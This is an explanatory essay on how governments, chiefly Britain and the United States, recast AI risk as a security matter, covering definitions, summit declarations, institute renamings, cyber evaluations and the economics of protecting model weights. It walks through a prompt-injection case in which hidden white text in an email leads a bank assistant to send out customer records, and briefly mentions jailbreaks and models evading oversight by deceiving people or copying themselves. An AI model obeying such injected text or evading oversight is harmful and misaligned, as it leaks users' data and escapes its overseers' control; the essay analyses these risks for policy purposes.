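# AI risk as a security matter: how governments frame the protection of the digital economy from hostile states and criminals

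## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a security matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when it fails, when somebody attacks it, or when somebody puts it to hostile use. Governments that treat AI risk as a security matter focus on hostile people, such as foreign intelligence officers who copy a company's model, fraudsters who use chatbots to write their letters, and intruders who corrupt software that a hospital depends on. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States has also dropped "safety" from the name of its testing body. Much of what officials want to defend belongs to the digital economy, the part of the economy that depends on networks, software and data, such as payments, cloud services and online trade.

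In everyday English "safety" and "security" mean nearly the same thing, and in AI policy neither has a settled meaning. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network-equipment company, says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define the two terms inconsistently. Some of the disagreement is only about labels, but some of it determines which dangers a public body will study.

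### Accident and attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a 2025 paper by the Ohio State University computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff, distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that its secrets stay secret, its contents stay unaltered and its service keeps running. A security problem therefore requires an asset, an adversary who wants to take or damage it, and a vulnerability that gives the adversary access to it. Without an adversary, any flaw in the system is a safety problem.

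They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To catch errors, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch shows that noise has garbled the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who rewrites the message on purpose, because unlike noise she can adapt to the defence by computing a new checksum for her forgery. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that also depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

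Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, put the same contrast in mathematical terms. Many safety problems are risk minimisation problems, in which the designer looks for the system that does the least harm on average under roughly stable conditions. A security problem is a "min-max" game, in which the designer looks for the system whose worst case is least bad, because an attacker will search for that worst case and search again after every repair. A low failure rate in testing is therefore less reassuring when there is an attacker. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 100,000, its owner can expect roughly that rate to continue while the customers stay the same, but an attacker who finds the conversation that causes the mistake can repeat it 100,000 times.

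### One leak, two explanations

Suppose a bank gives an AI assistant access to its customers' account records. A customer named Anna Kovacs asks for her March statement, and the assistant shows her the statement of another Anna Kovacs. Nobody meant any harm. The bank's engineers will want to know how often the mix-up happens and which requests cause it, and they can probably fix it by making the assistant match account numbers instead of names.

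Now suppose that a fraudster emails a complaint to the bank. Below the complaint, in white letters on a white background, he has typed an instruction to send the latest customer records to an outside address. When a clerk asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, it sends the records, because it has no reliable way to tell text it should summarise from orders it should carry out. This is called prompt injection. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) describes a close parallel, in which a malicious email causes an email agent to leak its user's correspondence, and warns that nobody yet knows how to secure such agents completely. This time the bank needs to know who did it, what else he took, and whether he has tried other banks. A filter that blocks his wording may not block an attack that is worded differently.

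The two leaks are equally bad for the customers, and restricting the assistant to the records it needs for its work limits both. Rescorla describes the current best practice in much the same way, as assuming that the model will misbehave and restricting the damage it can do.

A safety flaw can also become a security flaw without any change in the software. If a criminal hears about the confusion over names, opens an account as Anna Kovacs and asks for "her" statement, he is exploiting the engineers' accidental flaw. Lin and colleagues also describe how a breach of security can cause a failure of safety, as when a hijacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes. Rescorla calls it "conventional (but not universal)" to sort cases by whether the input is malicious. He finds the distinction blurriest when a user asks a chatbot for something without knowing that its designers wanted to rule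 it out.

### Where others draw the line

The British government started from a much wider idea of safety. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", and limited AI security to protecting AI systems from malicious attack. By that standard, both of the bank's leaks are safety failures, and the fraudster's is also a security failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines the terms in nearly the same way. It considers a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code.

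Other writers make security the larger category. Qi and colleagues cite the security researcher Joseph Thacker as an example. His *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023) proposes dividing the field into the security of applications built on AI, the models themselves, and the open-source projects developers use to run them.

British ministers have used "security" in both a narrow and a wide sense, at one point on the same day. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the AI Security Institute's new name in a letter of 24 February to the chair of the Commons science committee. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which have a human culprit. In a ministerial statement of the same date, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well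 as from malicious actors, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. This wider sense covers risks with no hostile person behind them, such as a model escaping its makers' control, and so includes a large part of what "safety" meant in 2023.

Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out, and only the context shows which. When DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, its English version promised "AI safety and security", according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose contributors are mostly from Chinese institutions, lists "Misuse and Criminal Risks" first among five areas of risk, though its English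 title mentions only "safety". A British official might class those risks as security. Governments can therefore use different terms for the same danger, or sign a shared statement while interpreting its terms differently.

Qi and colleagues also suggest a test based on more than intent: safety work protects the world from the system, while security work protects the system from the world. They apply it to the dispute over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its built-in limits. Sceptics point out that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken chatbot gives is often too naive to use, so no practical harm follows. A security specialist can accept that and still call the jailbreak a failure, because an outsider broke a limit that was part of the system. Trying to break the limits early has some value when the models behind them keep getting stronger.

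Older industries have used the terms "safety" and "security" for decades. Negotiators of nuclear treaties dealt with accidents and malicious acts separately, and as a result different rules developed for sharing information about each. Qi and colleagues argue that confusion between the terms is the greater danger in AI. They warn that researchers may campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include defence against attackers, while legislators who distinguish safety from security write a law that doesn't cover attacks.

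The intent test remains the most useful starting point, but it needs one change. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security matter, yet their formal definition covers only attacks on the AI system. To fit official practice, the definition must also cover misuse that leaves the system intact, such as when a swindler has a chatbot write a persuasive letter to a victim. AI security is then the effort to prevent harm caused by people who attack AI systems, steal them or use them to attack others. AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including accidents and systems that act against their makers' intentions, and the term is widely used to cover misuse too.

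### Three things that officials call AI security

Officials use "AI security" to mean three different things. One is protecting society, including bank customers, patients, companies and voters, from attackers who use AI. In these attacks the AI system is only a tool, and it may be working perfectly.

Another is protecting AI systems from attack. This protects the companies that build the systems and everybody who relies on them from intruders, dishonest employees and people who plant false material in training data. The most valuable thing to steal is often a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

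Officials also use "AI security" to mean keeping their country's technological lead. In this sense, they want to protect national industry and state power from rival states and those states' companies. A foreign laboratory can narrow the lead without attacking anyone's computers, by hiring gifted researchers and building a better model through legitimate work.

These aims often align. Stealing a copy of an American model for a foreign government, for example, undermines at least two of them. But they can also conflict. If a model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, giving banks in many countries access to it would help protect the public but would also give foreigners a national advantage. An official who has promised "security" could still choose either aim.

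A single sentence of policy can combine protecting society, protecting a country's intellectual property and promoting its industry. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Donald Trump declares it the policy of the United States "to promote AI innovation and security". He begins with protection of society, through the modernisation of government and private computer systems to "harden them against external threats". He then undertakes to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Theft of a model's weights fits this phrase, so it covers attacks on AI systems, but the object of protection is now American ingenuity. "Exploitation" is also loose enough to include distillation, in which a competitor trains one model on the outputs of another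 and may never break into anything. The sentence closes with a promise "to cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", which is industrial policy and mentions no attacker.

Trump could fairly reply that the closing clause belongs to "innovation" and the earlier ones to "security", but he does not separate them, so a reader who wanted only safer hospital computers also gets a programme for national leadership. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), by a former acting technical director at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, makes a related complaint. It says people increasingly use "AI security" to mean stopping China from stealing the leading companies' models, and pay too little attention to whether the models are secure in use. A company can protect its models well from theft and still sell an assistant that obeys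 instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

### The digital economy and its attackers

Most firms in the digital economy rent computing power and storage from cloud providers, which serve many customers from the same data centres, and build their products from software components that thousands of other firms also use. Sharing saves money, and a specialist provider may defend its systems better than a small company could. But a flaw in a shared component is present wherever that component is installed, and a breakdown at a provider stops the work of all its customers.

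Attackers can also get in through connected accounts. Companies routinely give an outside service a digital key, or token, so that it can read their records without a person logging in each time. In August 2025 a breach of the Salesloft–Drift service exposed tokens that linked it to customers' systems at Salesforce, a company that stores sales and customer records. An attacker with these tokens didn't have to break through each company's own defences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* reports that more than seven hundred companies lost control of data.

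AI assistants lengthen these chains. The bank in the example above would probably rent its model from one company, run it on another's computers and connect it to software from several more. Rescorla describes such arrangements as systems of "mutually suspicious actors", any one of which can make the whole system misbehave. If hundreds of banks rent the same model, a trick that works on one bank's assistant may work on many others.

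The people who exploit these connections differ in their aims and resources. A state's own intelligence or military service usually wants secrets, technology or the ability to disrupt an opponent in a crisis. Because it is publicly funded, it can work for years on a target that will never earn money. State-backed groups are contractors, companies or gangs that a government pays, directs or knowingly shelters. They add to the government's capacity and let it deny involvement, and some of them also steal for their own profit. Criminals want money and tend to choose victims who offer the best return for the least effort, so moderate defences can be enough to divert them to other targets but may barely delay a determined state.

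Security specialists build this ranking into their standards. The research institute RAND has drawn up security levels for protecting model weights, summarised in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. A company at level 1 can hold off amateurs. Level 3 covers defence against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. These attackers are harder to tell apart in an investigation, because a criminal and an intelligence officer may use the same tools and exploit the same weakness to get in. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers both use general-purpose AI in their operations.

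The type of attacker also affects how a government can respond. In his June order, Trump tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter a fraudster within reach of the police, but it is much less likely to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never leaves home. Governments dealing with hostile states rely more on sanctions, diplomacy and export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners.

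### Securitisation

In 1998 the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of what happens when politicians start treating an issue as a security matter, a process they called securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), one of several studies that apply the theory to AI, summarises its parts. A securitising actor, typically somebody with authority, tells an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, the referent object. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor gains legitimacy for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary procedure. For example, a minister (the actor) might tell parliament (the audience) that foreign theft of AI models endangers the survival of the nation (the referent object), and ask for power to inspect laboratories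 in secret (the exceptional measure).

The theory concerns persuasion, so whether a securitisation succeeds does not show whether the threat was real. Not every use of the word "security" counts as securitisation. A bank that repairs its software, or a regulator that tells it to, is doing ordinary work. The referent object, meaning the thing under threat, was traditionally the state, but speakers can also name something larger. Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritisation for cases in which many smaller security concerns are organised around a global threat. When AI is framed this way, the referent object is usually humanity as a whole. The choice of referent object affects who counts as a partner. A government that fears for its own nation's position will see a rival's progress in AI as part of the danger, whereas one that fears for humanity has a reason to ask the same rival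 for help.

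## How did governments move from AI safety to AI security?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments issued joint declarations at four international summits on AI. Safety was the main theme of the first declaration, but the word does not appear in the fourth. In the same period, Britain and the United States renamed their testing institutes, and British ministers began to speak of AI largely as a matter of national security.

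### The four summit declarations

The list of signatories changed from summit to summit.

| Summit | Signatories | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the European Union | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
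| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time. The participants thought serious harm could come from "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control", and they worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also said that fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias needed attention. The declaration uses the word "security" only in "cybersecurity" and "food security", and it mentions no enemy. The participants wanted safe AI "for the good of all", and China could join on the same terms as the United States.

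Governments added security to their language on AI at the Seoul summit, whose texts the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the first text, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and ranked innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. A day later, ministers from the larger group in the table wrote repeatedly of "safety and security" together. They warned that a model might help hostile "non-state actors" make chemical or biological weapons, and gave the same weight to the risk that models might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out, in time for the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

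The Paris meeting, the AI Action Summit, had a different agenda. Its closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, is mostly about jobs, energy use, market concentration and wider access to AI. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. But they did not mention weapons, misuse, national security or the thresholds that ministers had promised nine months earlier.

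*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published, has a short passage on security headed "Secure and Trusted AI". It commits the signatories to very little. They recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, but didn't say who might attack the systems. Governments with such different enemies could hardly have agreed on a list of hostile states. The embassy lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel among the supporters, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

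The summits therefore explain only part of the change. Their participants gradually dropped safety as a theme, but apart from one sentence in Seoul, they did not replace it with a focus on hostile actors. Individual governments did, above all those of Britain and the United States.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris

According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the Paris statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and wanted more on the "harder questions" of national security. Twycross (2025), a culture minister who had answered for the government in the House of Lords, gave the same two reasons in a letter that July. Clark (2025) said in a March written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that Britain had sought wording that balanced opportunity with security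 but had failed to reach agreement on all of it. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on the workforce.

None of these replies identifies a disputed passage. In April 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, told the BBC that he too found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. The government's stated objection, though, was to what the statement left out, and the statement does leave out national security.

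This explanation became less convincing a year later, when Britain signed the New Delhi declaration. That text contains nothing about national security either, and its drafters described most of its guidelines and platforms as voluntary. Ministers may have come to expect less of summit declarations, or their published reasons for refusing to sign in Paris may have been incomplete.

Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described Britain's strategy as "falling into lockstep" with President Trump's. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington and told the BBC that the decision was about Britain's own national interest. The timing fits the suspicion, but no published evidence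 settles the matter.

The American position was different, though Washington gave no formal reasons for it. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had declined "apparently for contrary reasons". The best guide to American thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that his government would resist excessive regulation, that AI would stay free of "ideological bias", and that workers would benefit from it. The Paris signatories had called for coordinated international governance and "inclusive" AI, and Meyer reports that many people thought the call for inclusive AI alone ruled out an American signature.

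Vance disliked talk of AI safety, but he did warn about foreign enemies. CBS News reported that he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech, and that he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He did not name China, but he warned allies that partnership with such regimes "never pays off". Britain had asked for a shared text to say more about security, while Vance wanted fewer shared rules and treated security largely as the protection of an American lead.

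### Kyle's announcement in Munich

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In his letter to the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle also described a new criminal misuse team, which would study crime and security problems with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* adds that the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, in support of a plan to outlaw tools built for that purpose.

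The letter also describes a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess AI's "dual-use" scientific abilities, meaning those that can serve both civilian research and weapons programmes. Kyle listed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, among the institute's other partners. He had told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their makers released them openly.

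Kyle said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He wrote that other parts of his department would deal with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through work on AI assurance. AI assurance means checking AI products before and during use. He did not exclude loss of control, and the letter repeats the warning about it from his ministerial statement.

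Kyle kept most of the dangers his predecessors had listed at Bletchley, but he had a smaller group of partners in mind. There, they had resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks with countries that included China. In the version of his statement on Parliament's website, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle promised to share the institute's research "with our allies" and called on "the democratic world" to rally together and keep its leadership in AI.

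### From AISI to CAISI in Washington

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that officials had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that innovators would no longer have to put up with it. But he also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards".

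Lutnick could say both because he objected to security as a reason for restricting American companies but accepted it as a reason for testing their models by agreement and for examining foreign ones. CAISI's tasks reflect this position. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also examines "adversary AI systems" for covert foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden ways in that a manufacturer or intruder can use later. Its last task, which belongs to trade policy, is to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

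Americans disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the decision as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, sees a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Each view fits some of the body's tasks. Testing whether models can help with weapons is still safety work in the wide sense of 2023, but when the body lobbies against foreign regulation, it represents the American AI industry, whose products it is also supposed to examine.

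### How much changed in Britain?

British critics objected to the renaming on several grounds. Birtwistle told Say that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He said the government had earlier promised to use the institute against a range of harms to people and society, and that it was no longer clear who would deal with them. He also thought the narrower focus was out of step with what the public expected, whereas Kyle claimed in his letter that the change brought the institute closer to those expectations, but neither cited a survey.

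Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute that often criticises the technology industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was preparing to use frontier models in military and intelligence work. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She warned that a testing body that examined them superficially "under the banner of security" could declare them fit for use too early, and she wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore the use of AI in public services.

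The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, made the opposite complaint. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (ITIF, 2025), it accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow risks instead of founding an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, answered that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle also said that its work "won't change". The institute's early history only partly supports them. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the institute's remit already included crime and security, but also the wider effects of AI on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the strength of safety measures. Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore everything from "social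 harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer found that it had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in systems for transport and the emergency services. Hogarth's claim that security had always come first is reasonable, but the institute had also worked on other things, and Kyle's promise that the work would stay the same is hard to square with his decision to leave bias out.

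The institute's work since then counts against some of the stronger predictions of 2025. Meyer wrote that it was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* predicted that it would devote itself to countering cyber threats. Yet in July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, which is safety work even in the narrow sense. Partners including Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic contributed money and computing power. The AI Security Institute's website also features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people, which is close to the work on public opinion that Meyer thought the institute had given up.

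The same website prominently features more conventional security research. In one study, the institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A shorter gap matters to officials because a company can cut off a criminal's access to a closed model but cannot recall a downloaded copy of an open one.

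The AI Security Institute still covers most of the subjects it did under its old name, and now describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about bias is still valid, because Kyle explicitly excluded the subject and none of the AI Security Institute's featured work covers it.

Khlaaf's warning is harder to judge. The institute has moved closer to industry and has announced a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind. Close ties can help it test unreleased models, which outsiders can do only with the maker's permission, and they do not prove that the tests are lenient. But the best-known tests measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands. Khlaaf was asking whether the armed forces can rely on a model that someone else is attacking, and a high hacking score is little evidence of that.

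### Ministers' speeches of April 2026

By the spring of 2026 two British ministers were making security central to their case on AI, though they meant different things by it. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, spoke on 22 April at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, in Glasgow. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) recalled the ZX Spectrum, a cheap home computer of 1982 that inspired the programmers who built Britain's digital economy. He said criminals and hostile states were now turning that economy into a weapon against the country. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, were attacking children's nurseries, he said, and some states would rather "quietly hollow us out" than confront Britain directly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the past year,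 over twice as many as in the year before.

Jarvis concluded that the cyber security of British business is a matter of national security. He announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including practical help for small and medium-sized firms, and a pledge under which large organisations would make their boards responsible for security and require certified defences from their suppliers. He also asked the frontier AI companies to develop defensive systems with the government, because he did not think Britain could protect its critical infrastructure by buying finished products. The immediate reason was Mythos, a new Anthropic model that AISI had tested and that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems.

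Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, spoke six days later at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Her speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), was mainly about national strength, whereas Jarvis had talked mainly about protecting firms and public services. She called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and argued for "AI sovereignty", by which she meant depending less on others in strategically important areas. She said Britain would invest £500 million in its own AI companies and make itself an "indispensable partner" to other countries. She dismissed calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests.

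In this plan, AISI's expertise in testing had become a source of diplomatic influence, a purpose its founders had not stressed. Kendall said that the institute had verified Anthropic's claims about Mythos and that many countries wanted to work with Britain on such questions, including through the international network of institutes that Britain chairs. Neither minister discussed models that escape human control, a danger that Kyle had been careful to keep on the institute's list.

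Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan is minister for AI. On 12 October 2026 Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London with both contested words in its title, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The same day the government announced defensive measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that they include changes to the law and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

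Responsibility seems to be moving towards the centre of government. Kyle was head of the technology department when he renamed the institute, but the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Whitehall, took the lead in publishing the October measures. It had also announced Jade Leung's appointment as the institute's vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote directly to the prime minister in a public letter of 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

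The institute still only does research and has no regulatory powers, which has become a point of dispute. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but describes its path as "delicate" as demands for regulation grow. In her July 2025 letter about the Paris refusal, Twycross had already promised AI legislation that would fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

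## Why would AI have to be developed securely?

A company develops AI securely if it protects the model, the training data and the computers that hold them from theft and tampering while the work is still under way. Engineers call this approach secure by design, as opposed to adding protection once the product is on sale. Any sensible company does some of it for its own sake. Officials who treat AI risk as a security matter go further, because they want developers to do more than their own interest would lead them to do. The argument for that position has five steps:

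1. Capable AI gives power to whoever controls it.
2. Hostile actors want that power.
3. The digital economy depends on systems that they could damage with it.
4. Developers left alone spend too little on protection.
5. Governments should therefore require the protection or supply it.

The conclusion in the last line needs its own support, because a market's failure does not prove that a government would do better.

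According to a 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power", perhaps through espionage or sabotage. The argument for secure development also holds for much smaller dangers, as long as a theft would hurt other people much more than it hurts the company that lost the model.

### Capable AI as a source of power

The evidence is strongest for hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could handle the cyber tasks of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically require at least ten years' experience. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a March 2026 NCSC finding that the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half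 of it within eighteen months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar exercise, a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 steps. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the score is good evidence that the models could break into small, poorly defended companies, but weaker evidence that they could break into a well-guarded bank.

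How much AI helps someone build a weapon depends on what they lack. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. The main obstacle was the nuclear material, which is much harder to get than the knowledge. Many ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are easier to obtain, but the laboratory technique is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so a model that gives good practical advice could make more difference with these weapons.

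A stolen model is also useless without computers to run it on. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. A state can easily obtain these, but a lone fraudster probably can't. The premise therefore holds best for governments and well-funded gangs, and for work that was mainly limited by a shortage of skill.

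### Do hostile actors want it?

States and criminals already use AI in their attacks, so they clearly want better tools. There is also some evidence, though less, that they try to get inside AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and software for training advanced models. It also describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote jobs at American companies.

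The engineer took designs and software, and the North Koreans may have wanted the wages as much as the research. Neither case involved the theft of a finished frontier model. But an employer that can hire a foreign operative by mistake could also give that person access to its most valuable files. Gekker and colleagues note that an insider could steal years of research in minutes.

### The damage they could do

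The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how a leaked hacking capability can spread through shared software. Gekker and colleagues attribute its worldwide effects to a combination of North Korea's aims, the way Britain's National Health Service had built its computer systems, and the maturing of Bitcoin. Without these circumstances, the same capability might have done little harm. The digital economy is vulnerable to such attacks, but any figure for the damage from a future theft is a guess.

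Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and reported that it found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla could use the results to fix Firefox, but a thief with the same model could find the same flaws and use them to break in. Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage, because they have similar tools and can often exploit a flaw before the software's owners distribute a fix, though he says defenders may eventually remove most of the flaws.

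### Why a developer might spend too little

Gekker and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to avoid the highest levels of protection because each further layer costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 specialists, similarly blames underinvestment in safety on "privatized profits but socialized harms". Economists call such harms externalities.

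As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer can spend $60 million a year on extra protection that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. One theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $10 billion in fraud, repairs and stopped work. The average yearly saving is the loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of theft, which is four percentage points.

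| Invented figures | Developer only | All parties together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $1 billion | $11 billion |
| Average yearly saving | $40 million | $440 million |
| Yearly cost of protection | $60 million | $60 million |
| Net result | $20 million worse off | $380 million better off |

The developer declines, which is the right decision by its own accounts. This can happen even if no one at the company is careless or ill-intentioned.

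The protection is worth its cost when the total loss from a theft exceeds $1.5 billion, because 4% of $1.5 billion is $60 million. If the developer's own loss is fixed at $1 billion, the loss to others must exceed $0.5 billion. It could fall below that if similar models were soon free to download, because the thief would then gain little from stealing one. The protection would also not be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of theft by only half a percentage point, since it would save all parties $55 million and cost $60 million.

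It can also fail in the opposite direction. If a theft cost the developer $2 billion, the protection would save it $80 million a year, and the developer would buy it unprompted. A model's weights may be worth billions, according to Gekker and colleagues, but that doesn't show that large developers are already in this position. The value of the weights is a poor measure of the loss, because a thief takes a copy and the developer can go on selling the original.

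#### What might make developers pay

Commey's mathematical model of the decision to release an AI model includes a term for the share of outside harm that a laboratory takes into account. That share is zero in the example above. If it rose to just 5%, or $0.5 billion of the $10 billion, the developer would break even on the protection, so a modest push could be enough.

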